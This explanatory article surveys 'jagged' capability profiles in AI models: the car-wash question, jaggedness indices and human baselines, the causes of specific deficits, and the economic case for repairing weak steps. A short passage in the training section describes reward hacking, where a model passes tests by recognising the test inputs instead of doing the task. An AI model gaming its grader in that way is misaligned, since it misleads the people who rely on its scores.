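# Uneven capability profiles in AI systems and the incentives to fix specific weaknesses

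## What it means for an AI system to be strong overall and weak at particular tasks

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do expert work on one task and fail at another that most people would find easier. In the best-known example of 2026, a user tells the model that they want to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The user should drive, because the car has to be there, but many of the strongest models of the time recommended walking. Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, contrasted this answer with such models' ability to rework a code base of 100,000 lines or find previously unknown security flaws in software.

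The question had been circulating for some months. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, reports an early version from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, who asked about a repair shop instead of a car wash. In early 2026 Felix Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, measured how common the error was by making each model choose between "walk" and "drive". On a single try, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose walking. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. A polling company then gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose driving. Because more than a quarter of people also got it wrong, the models' error is a little less surprising than its fame suggests, but only seven of the 53 models did better than the people.

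### Capability profiles, deficits and jaggedness

Calling an AI system strong overall is a claim about its average performance. Developers usually compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and then combine the scores. A capability profile instead lists a system's scores on many kinds of task separately. A deficit, or weakness, is a kind of task on which the system does much worse than its general level would suggest. For example, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner recalls that several leading models of 2024 got about half of a set of doctoral-level science questions right but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

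Jaggedness is a property of the whole profile. It measures how far the profile departs in shape from the human one, with strengths and weaknesses in unexpected places. The comparison with people is part of the definition, as Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, explain. No single person is equally good at everything, and even the average of a large group has its peaks and valleys. A model with the same peaks and valleys as people would count as smooth, whatever its level, and a model that fell short of people by the same margin on every task would count as smooth too. (The same paper proposes an index that reduces a profile to one number.)

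Any claim about how uneven a model's abilities are needs a human baseline, meaning the scores of a defined group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters because a model can look strong in programming compared with average adults but ordinary compared with professional programmers. Without a baseline, most readers would have wrongly guessed that nearly everyone answers the car-wash question correctly.

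The average gap in an AI system's knowledge can also understate the gaps its users encounter. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares this knowledge to pylons holding up a bridge. Answers are reliable near a pylon and least reliable in the middle of a long span. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In Gans's full model, where the pylons stand at random points, the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

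Doubling the number of pylons in the example cuts the spans to 1 metre and 4 metres. Every step becomes safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. Gans gives this as one reason why better average scores can coexist with surprising failures. The result depends on growth adding pylons in the same proportion everywhere. A developer who could see the longest spans and add pylons there first would make the spans more even.

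### From Moravec's paradox to jagged intelligence

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning needed relatively little computation and low-level perception needed a great deal, so machines could outdo people at some demanding tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. This became known as Moravec's paradox. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, was similarly uneven. It could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, as Morris and colleagues note in their history of the subject.

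The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One part of the experiment used 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do, all related to inventing a product and bringing it to market. The other part used a single business case, designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, that required consultants to combine figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews.

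"Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" compares consultants working with and without AI. Across 18 tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work, finished 25.1% faster and produced results of about 40% higher quality. They did worse on a separate business case, where 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. The frontier in the title is the line between tasks that AI can and cannot do. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side.

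The experiment no longer measures the abilities of current AI, since GPT-4 is several generations old, and a single case designed to cause failure cannot establish how common such cases were. Its lasting finding is that many professionals working in their own field accepted the model's wrong answers.

In 2024 Karpathy applied the word "jagged" to the systems themselves rather than to the frontier. He wrote of "jagged intelligence", meaning that the systems do some things extremely well by human standards and fail catastrophically at others, and that it is not always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with human abilities, which he described, in words that Metz quotes, as "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood". In 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its laboratory Google DeepMind, also took up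 the idea. Karpathy's contrast with people is too neat if taken literally, and by the end of that year Karpathy (2025) himself recommended, in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, a diagram in which human intelligence is also jagged, in a different way.

### How developers train a model

Training happens in stages, and each can leave its own gaps. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to predict each next piece. The model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and many habits of human writing. Tuning then turns this text predictor into an assistant that responds to requests. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, then compare answers it has produced, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer.

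During 2025 the laboratories added another major stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards the attempts that scored well. The grader, which gives the score, may be a program, another model or a person. A reward is verifiable when an automatic check produces it. For a mathematics problem, the check can compare the result with a known answer. For code, it can be a unit test, a small program that runs the code and checks for the expected output. An RL environment consists of the tasks, the grader and the simulated setting in which the model acts. An environment for office work might contain a mock inbox, a folder of files and a list of jobs.

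In reinforcement learning (RL) against automatic checks, a model tries many routes to an answer without being shown how to reach it, and training strengthens the routes that succeed. Karpathy says the tuning stage is short and uses little compute, whereas this kind of RL can run for much longer, and he credits it with most of the progress of 2025. He also links it to jaggedness, since ability rises most steeply near the tasks in the training environments.

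A grader can only reward what it checks. A program that passes its tests by recognising the test inputs earns full marks but is useless for any other input. Earning a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted is called reward hacking. Because of it, a model may learn the wrong thing even from a task with an automatic check.

### A model and its harness

Users usually use a trained network through a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test or in everyday use. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, is one example. With GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, Codex keeps notes during long jobs and lets the model search earlier material that no longer fits in its context window, the text it can take in at one time.

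A product can compensate for a weakness in its underlying model. If a model multiplies unreliably, for example, the software around it can pass multiplication to a calculator. Instructions alone can also have a large effect. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question twenty times in each of six conditions. With no added instructions, the model never answered correctly. Telling it about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score to 30%. Instructing it to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the score to 85%.

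Added instructions can also make a model fail at a question it otherwise answers correctly. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested those step-by-step instructions on the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With those instructions alone, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When they were placed inside two longer sets of instructions, like those companies use in real products, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one set and 6 out of 20 with the other. These are small experiments on one question, but they show that evidence of a failure in a model may not apply to a product built on it, or the reverse.

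### Four sources of a deficit

Weaknesses that look alike from the outside can have different causes, and the cause largely determines what a fix would involve. Four causes are worth distinguishing.

A model may be weak at a task because the encoding of its input hides information the task requires. Software splits text into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and passes each one to the model as a number. The model therefore receives the word "strawberry" as a few numbers that don't show its letters. To count the r's, it must have learned the spelling of each token from elsewhere. Leading models miscounted them until developers "patched" the problem, in Karpathy's word. Training on more ordinary prose does little to fix this kind of weakness, but giving the model a tool that counts letters fixes it immediately.

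Some weaknesses arise because the training data contains too little relevant material, though the model could learn from it if there were more. Metz points out that the internet records what people do on computers far more fully than what they do with their hands, and models that learn from it have the same imbalance. GPT-4 played chess much better than its predecessor, and Karpathy thinks the main cause was the large number of chess games OpenAI had added to the pretraining text, though many people credit general progress. Karpathy is speaking from memory and gives no measurement, so the example illustrates how adding data can fix a weakness but does not prove that it did here.

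In other cases there is plenty of data but no training signal, because nobody has a good way to score an attempt. Toner mentions business strategy, where the results may not be known for years, and planning a child's summer around camps, dates, reviews and friends' plans. Models can also have this kind of weakness within a field where they are otherwise strong, such as programming. Tests can show whether code works, and models write a lot of working code. It is harder to score whether code is simple and pleasant to maintain, and Karpathy complains that models' code is often bloated and that he could not get them to simplify a small program of his.

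Finally, a model may lack access to the context a task requires or to the physical world. Toner describes a colleague who manages research money at her university. The work involves several awkward web portals, guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. Little of that context exists in a form that anyone could paste into a chatbot.

Physical tasks also require a model to perceive and act in time. In *DrivingBench* (2026), four models that accept images and text tried to drive a real Toyota Corolla round a course marked with cones. Only one of their 11 attempts, GPT-6 Astra's second, reached the finish. It took 322 seconds to cover 134.7 metres, well below walking pace. Claude Fable 5.1 covered 9%, 10% and 45% of the course in its three attempts, and during some of them the car stood still while the model worked out its next command. The other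 two models never got past roughly the first 15 metres. Lack of access cannot fully explain these results, because all four models had a car to drive. Weaknesses often have more than one source, and a shortage of data about driving from the driver's seat probably contributed here.

The car-wash question fits none of the four neatly. Its text contains everything needed to answer it. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) looked for the cause by comparing the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the final word. Six gave "walk" the higher probability in every phrasing of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance shifted all seven towards "drive", while changing the user's goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction. As the distance grew, the preference for walking faded along much the same curve as for a trip to a coffee shop, where nobody needs to bring a car,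 so the answer depended almost entirely on the distance.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of these errors, though the evidence is incomplete. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions in which the numbers suggest a calculation but a plain fact makes the plan impossible. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake in 54.8% of them. The researchers kept questions that had caused failures, so this figure does not estimate how often users run into such errors. When asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task, models could often supply it. But the researchers ran this check on cases in which a model had already noticed the problem and gone ahead anyway, where one would expect it to know the fact.

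A model can get the car wash question wrong even when it has the relevant fact. In a later poll by Opper, the company that had run the 53-model test, Claude Opus 4.7 chose walking, but its written explanation ended with the conclusion that the car must go there. The most likely cause is that pretraining text often links short distances with walking but rarely states that a car has to be present to be washed, because readers already know it. The failure would then resemble one caused by sparse training data, since the model has learned the fact but training has given it too little weight relative to the stronger association with walking.

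### Four views on whether deficits get fixed

People who agree on all this still disagree about what will happen to the weaknesses. One view is that developers will fix the deficits that lose them sales through targeted repair, which is work aimed at one specific deficit, such as new training tasks, data or tools. This depends on buyers noticing the deficit and on the repair being worth its price. A second view is that general progress will close gaps without targeted work, through transfer, where training on some tasks improves performance on others. This depends on how far transfer reaches. A third, more pessimistic view is that deficits will last wherever nobody can check success automatically or sell the result. The open questions are then how much human work falls into this category and whether better graders can shrink it. The fourth view is that some deficits are better left alone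 or worked around, because a tool or a human colleague already covers them at lower cost, or because supplying the missing ability would be dangerous.

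## How gaps in ability are found and measured

To track whether an AI system's weaknesses are shrinking, researchers must choose the tasks, decide whose performance to compare with, and put very different scores on one scale. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a method for all three steps in January 2026. Their jaggedness index reduces a capability profile to one number, so that a new model can be compared with its predecessor.

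### From task scores to a jaggedness index

The gaps an evaluation finds depend on how it divides up ability, and Morris and colleagues compare three frameworks for doing so. The first uses cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, which give a short list of ten to twenty headings. But a list drawn from human psychology can miss skills that people lack, and it is unclear how well a good score on a memory test predicts useful work. The second uses practical skills, such as writing or coding, which mean more to a buyer and match many existing benchmarks. But the European Commission's catalogue lists about 14,000 skills, and any shortlist is partly arbitrary. The third, deployed impacts, starts from what people use AI for. It may suit policymakers best, but it lags because it counts a task only once people use AI for it.

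The human baseline can be a representative sample of adults or a group of experts. Data on ordinary adults are easier to find. Experts make a better comparison where safety or money is at stake, for example when people worry that a model could match a professional programmer at breaking into computers. In the basic version of the method, neither the model nor the people have tools such as calculators or search engines.

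Each score then becomes a z-score, which is the number of human standard deviations between the model and the human average:

z = (model's score − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far people's scores spread around their mean. A model can be so far ahead on one task that this result outweighs all its other results. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores, for example at 3, so that anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above +3.

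The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's clipped z-scores. It is 0 when the model is equally far ahead of people, or equally far behind them, on every task. Its maximum is 3 when the z-scores are clipped at 3.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong school students, who averaged 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. People averaged 64.2% on it, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 and 41%, so its z-scores are:

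- Mathematics: (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = +1.99
- Visual reasoning: (41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8 = −1.02

If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the model in roughly the top 3% of the contestants in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual reasoning (z) | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
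| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The mean rose and J fell by 0.60, so by this measure the newer model is stronger and more even across tasks. It improved on both tasks, but much more on the one where the older model was weak.

### How far the index can be trusted

These figures should be read only as Morris and colleagues present them, as an illustration of the method. With two tasks, J is always half the distance between the z-scores, so it adds no information beyond the difference between them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, J is (1.99 + 1.02) ÷ 2, or 1.50.

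Adding tasks makes J more informative, but the choice of tasks can reverse the result. A single unfixed weakness is enough to make unevenness appear to grow rather than shrink. Suppose the profile included a third task on which both models scored −3, the lower limit. J would then be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would count as the more jagged one, even though both models' mathematics and visual reasoning scores would be unchanged.

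The tests also cap how high a model can score. A perfect score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean on AIME and 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1, so a model that got everything right on both would still have a J of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations in mathematics but 2.59 in visual reasoning, so any large improvement would have made its abilities look more even.

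The baselines differ too, since the mathematics baseline comes from people who entered a hard competition and the puzzle baseline from a general sample. Measured against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the +3 limit in mathematics. J would then rise from 1.50 to 2.01 for the older model and from 0.91 to 1.26 for the newer one. Both would look considerably more jagged, though the newer model would still be smoother.

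Clipping creates a further problem as models surpass people. A model that scores +4 on one task and +10 on another is clipped to +3 on both. Its J is therefore 0, which indicates a perfectly even profile, although the original scores differ by six standard deviations. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and mention a median-based scale as an alternative. Without such a change, J will tend towards 0 once models comfortably beat people at most things, however much their strengths differ.

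J is most useful for comparing models on the same broad set of tasks with the same baselines, and only alongside the full profile.

### What a profile could tell regulators and users

A profile could help with safety because two models with the same average can be dangerous in different ways. Morris and colleagues contrast a model that is persuasive but often wrong about facts with one that is skilled at cyberattacks but easily talked out of its safeguards. They see arguments both for and against treating unevenness itself as a danger. A system with superhuman technical skill and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the damage. But a system with deep gaps needs human help to carry out a complicated plan, which may make it easier to control than one with more even abilities. They therefore recommend tracking a model's general minimum level of ability as well as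 its peaks, since an attack with a biological weapon, for example, requires several abilities at once.

They also expect systems with uneven abilities to work alongside employees, who would handle the tasks the systems do badly. Systems with more even abilities might have little effect on jobs until they became cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. Governments could get some warning by tracking which abilities are improving fastest. If models were rapidly getting better at finding software flaws, for example, banks and power companies would have time to strengthen their defences.

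Users who see a model do something brilliant may assume that it is at least competent at everything else. Publishing the model's capability profile could correct that impression, though Morris and colleagues concede that it might also confuse people. They present all of these ideas as hypotheses for later research.

### Profiles modelled on human intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used the cognitive approach to build a much broader profile. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The theory groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. They took ten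 broad abilities from it and gave each a maximum of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
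| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but three abilities did not improve at all. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, so the newer model is more uneven on this list. The Gemini example showed the opposite, but it used different models and a different scale, so the two results don't contradict each other. A claim that jaggedness is growing or shrinking therefore means little without the list of tasks it is based on.

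The most striking gap is long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it, such as a correction a user made yesterday. Developers work around its absence by feeding the model a very long text containing everything it might need. Similarly, they attach search tools to a model that recalls facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Long inputs are expensive, for instance, and they are inadequate for a job that builds on weeks of experience. A customer whose jobs are all short might reasonably consider the problem solved. The disagreement is about whether to assess the model alone or together with its harness, the software and tools around it.

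Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would get 9 points towards its total for speed, though it could not retain anything from one session to the next. This is a good argument against the total, but it does little to undermine the profile of individual scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the profile because a system could score 90% overall while having a form of amnesia.

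One framework for measuring AI abilities specifies the kinds of task but not the exact questions. This makes it harder for developers to train on the test and lets evaluators switch to better questions as they appear. However, people grade the systems by hand, so different graders may give the same system different total scores.

### Scoring tasks by what they demand

A model's average score is a poor guide to which questions it will get wrong. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They propose measuring how widely a system's successes spread across levels of difficulty, with a narrow spread indicating general ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has a wider spread than one that stops at difficulty 2, so the measure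 makes sense only for comparing systems of about the same strength.

Tasks have to be rated for difficulty before difficulty can be used to measure ability. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Length matters because ten easy additions are more likely to produce a mistake than one, even though the mathematics is no harder. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

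GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on. Zhou and colleagues then defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They used only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

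The difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time stays the same when the mix of questions changes. The model answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower its average to below 40%, but it would still succeed half the time at level 4.3.

In a study profiling 15 models, OpenAI's o1 answered the most questions correctly. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic and at picking out relevant information. They also seemed better at understanding other minds, but that result is based on only about 300 questions.

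The profiles can also help predict failures. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the ratings to estimate how likely an AI model was to answer each question correctly. They scored the predictions by how often a question the AI model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance. The average score was 0.84 on questions like those in the training data, 0.81 on tasks the statistical model had not seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

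The demands of a question explain many failures, but far from all. The car-wash question would probably rate low on nearly every scale, so this method would predict that a model would answer it correctly. Difficulty ratings work well for finding the limits of a model's ability, but less well for predicting errors on easy questions.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method to help organisations decide which jobs to give to AI. They began with 18 capabilities and had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate how much of each a question required. They dropped two capabilities because the raters disagreed too much about them, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions that required one capability often required others. The final set had 19,535 questions.

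Most questions require several capabilities at once, so a wrong answer isn't enough to identify which one was lacking. To address this, Prunty and colleagues calculated a margin for each capability, which is the model's level minus the level the question requires. They then combined the margins with a formula that gives more weight to the weakest one. Suppose a model has a margin of +3 on language and −1 on planning. A plain average would be +1, which translates into a 73% chance of success. Their formula gives −0.33 and a 42% chance, leaving out a constant that applies to all models.

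A statistical program then estimates the capability levels that best explain a model's right and wrong answers. Prunty and colleagues first tested this on 20 simulated systems whose levels they knew. Across the eight capabilities, the correlation between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. But the simulated systems followed the rules built into the program, and real models may not.

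Six real models from Google and OpenAI had similarly shaped profiles. On the program's logarithmic scale, the highest average estimates were for general knowledge (5.59), social cognition (4.08) and language (4.02). The lowest were for action planning (1.99), instrumental reasoning (1.22) and object permanence (0.29). Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception in planning, with 4.25 against 2.37 for the next best model.

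The estimates for the three weak areas are also the hardest to separate statistically. A lower level in each of these capabilities and a higher one in another would explain the answers nearly as well. The raw scores are another reason for caution. The models correctly answered 56.8% of the questions requiring instrumental reasoning and 59.0% of those requiring general knowledge. Nearly every question required both, so these percentages come from largely the same answers, and the wide gap between the estimates of 1.22 and 5.59 comes mostly from the statistical model. Object permanence is a more convincing weakness because its raw score was also low, at 45.8%.

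A demand of 4 in one capability is also not necessarily as hard for people as a demand of 4 in another, so measuring jaggedness from these profiles would require human scores on the same questions.

### Comparing fields by how long tasks take people

Human working time offers a common unit for comparing very different tasks. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses it to define a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long human professionals take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first calculated horizons mainly for software work and found that they doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields.

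A preliminary version of that comparison put the time horizon for operating a computer through its screen at about a hundredth of the horizon for software, science questions or mathematics contests. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes the pattern as similar exponential growth from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

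If two fields improve at the same rate, the weaker one gets better but never catches up. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings, so the weaker field would be nearly four years behind with a doubling every seven months, and a little over two years behind with a doubling every four. A particular task can therefore go from impossible to routine while the overall profile stays just as uneven, so people who say that a weakness is disappearing and people who say that jaggedness persists may both be right.

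The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for a model. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of them, typically in under two minutes, while the best systems of the time completed a little over 40%. Yet models could already take minutes to find information in texts that would take a person days to read. The OSWorld figures are old, but they show how one task can be quicker than another for people and still be harder for a model.

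### Finding gaps that no test covers

All of these methods measure performance only on tasks that their designers thought to include. Most of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed required neither spatial reasoning nor an understanding of other people, so a model could be very weak in either with little effect on its average score.

Many unexpected failures come to light through ordinary use. The error on the car-wash question did, but a screenshot of a silly answer doesn't show how often the model gives it. The later test of 53 models established how common the error was. People also share striking failures more readily than dull ones, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to an error's frequency. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the capability profile that users experience with the one from benchmarks. A large difference could mean that users struggle to write good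 prompts or that the benchmarks don't resemble users' tasks.

Developers can also hire people to look for failures, a practice called red-teaming. A persistent tester may find a failure in an afternoon that thousands of benchmark questions miss. But testers look where they expect trouble, so the results don't show how often a normal user will encounter failures. Prunty and colleagues add that any such testing covers only some of the combinations of demands that a system will face at work.

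Another productive way to find gaps is to make small changes to questions that a model already answers correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend such changes for detecting whether a developer has trained a model on the test itself. Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* gives an example based on the riddle in which a man must get a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river in a boat too small for all of them. In the new version the boat holds everything, so one trip is enough, but two reasoning models of the time still gave the multi-trip solution. The original riddle alone would not have shown whether they had worked out the answer or recalled it.

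The riddle belongs to a collection of 225 questions that Salesforce, a business software company, wrote to be easy for people and hard for models. Models' scores on it rose by about 30% when reasoning models arrived, which suggests that progress on hard problems carried over to simple ones. However, Salesforce counted a question as easy if it expected at least 10% of high-school students to solve it, so as many as 90% might fail. Such questions can reveal a deficit in models only if people answer them too, as the car-wash poll showed.

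Questions chosen because models fail them are best for discovering a kind of error. Measuring how common that error is requires a fresh sample of similar questions not selected for difficulty.

### Telling a missing ability from a failed test

A wrong answer may come from the model, the prompt, the harness or the scoring, and it makes sense to check the scoring first. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring problems found while testing models for business software at the company EPAM. When a model was asked to judge the same pieces of converted database code again, it changed its verdict on 16.2% of them, even on a setting meant to minimise randomness. In a stricter check, the researchers compared 216 pieces with the behaviour of the original database and could show that only 108 were correct. They also recommend running an agent that does nothing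 useful, because a high score would show that the test is broken.

Test results also depend on the prompt and the harness, which is the software surrounding the model. In one experiment, the same configuration change raised accuracy at sorting user requests by 4.6 percentage points in one application, lowered it by 3.4 points in another, and had no effect in a third. A tester who had tried only one application could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model. Changing one component at a time helps to locate the cause. When Grynets and colleagues switched models in an office assistant, the average number of actions it carried out per run ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. When they switched the harness, the average ranged only from 0.4 to 0.7. The model seems to have mattered more in that application, though they warn against generalising from this result.

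Reliable success under one fair prompt shows that a model can do a task, but repeated failures don't show that it can't, because another prompt might have worked. In the car-wash experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered correctly once an instruction told it to set out the situation and the task first. The instruction did not contain the answer, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to find it. A prompt that warns the model to think about where the car is would be weaker evidence, because it hints at the answer. Testers could try the same warning on a question where walking is right, such as how to collect a receipt from the car wash. If the model recommends driving there too, the warning has only replaced a habit of recommending walking with a habit of recommending driving.

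Testers can also break a task into parts. If a model states that a car must be present to be washed but still recommends walking to the car wash, more facts about cars are unlikely to help. This method is limited in large models because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) distinguishes three possible failures: the network may never compute a quantity it needs, may compute it but not use it, or may fail to keep it. To study them, the researchers built an artificial prediction task in which they knew every intermediate quantity, trained small networks on the final predictions alone, and examined what the networks had learned about those quantities. No one can yet do this with the same certainty for a commercial chatbot.

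Whether a system has an ability also depends on how ability is defined, which no experiment can settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether success under a prompt is enough for a system to count as having an ability. A carefully designed prompt is fair when a researcher is studying what a model could be made to do. But if a customer types a plain question and gets a wrong answer, the product has a weakness, even if an expert could have gotten the right one. Better default instructions may fix that weakness if the model has the ability, while a missing ability requires new training or a tool.

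## The case that developers will repair weaknesses that cost them money

Most paid work takes several steps, and a customer can often use the result only if every step succeeds. A weakness in one step can spoil a job that a model otherwise does very well. People who expect developers to fix such weaknesses argue that the repair would be worth a lot to customers and cost little compared with what developers already spend.

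### Why the weakest step is worth the most

Suppose an AI system processes insurance claims in eleven steps. It succeeds 99% of the time at ten of them and 50% of the time at the other one. If the steps fail independently, the chance of completing a claim is the product of the success rates:

0.99¹⁰ × 0.50 = 0.45, or 45%

Raising the weak step from 50% to 90% lifts the result to 81%, while perfecting the other ten lifts it only to 50%. A one-point gain on the weak step raises the result about twice as much as the same gain on a strong step, but the main reason for the gap is that the weak step has 50 points left to gain and each strong step has one.

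The repair also becomes more valuable as the rest of the model improves. If the ten other steps each succeeded 90% of the time, raising the weak one from 50% to 90% would raise the success rate of the whole job from 17% to 31%, a gain of 14 points. With the others at 99%, the gain from the same repair is 36 points.

Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (Imas) traces the model to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and gives the example of a cook who is useless if he follows only most of a recipe. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI and concludes that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) applies it to AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions on their own. One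 step with a low success rate is enough to make an agent unreliable.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms tend to give AI consecutive steps in a process, and that jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered. A step that AI does badly may therefore keep firms from using it for the steps on either side, even if it does those well. If so, a developer that fixed the weakness would gain sales from the neighboring steps as well.

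The calculation assumes that nobody catches a failure before it ruins the job. If failures are obvious and retries are cheap, a step that works half the time succeeds within four attempts 94% of the time, even if developers never fix the weakness. Handing the step to a person can also avoid much of the loss. The argument is strongest for errors that go unnoticed until late or are expensive to undo.

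### Reverse salients

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the experiment with consultants, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), he borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single technical or social problem of the kind that often stalled the growth of electrical systems. In military use, the term means a stretch of the front line that has fallen behind the rest. Engineers concentrate on such a problem because it holds back the rest of the system.

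Mollick's main example is slide decks. Language models could already summarise a book well, but to make slides they had to write code that drew each one, and the results were dull. Google then released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw a whole slide as a single picture, and its NotebookLM began to turn the same kind of summary into polished presentations. Mollick also says that models improved rapidly at mathematics once their weakness at it became an obvious obstacle.

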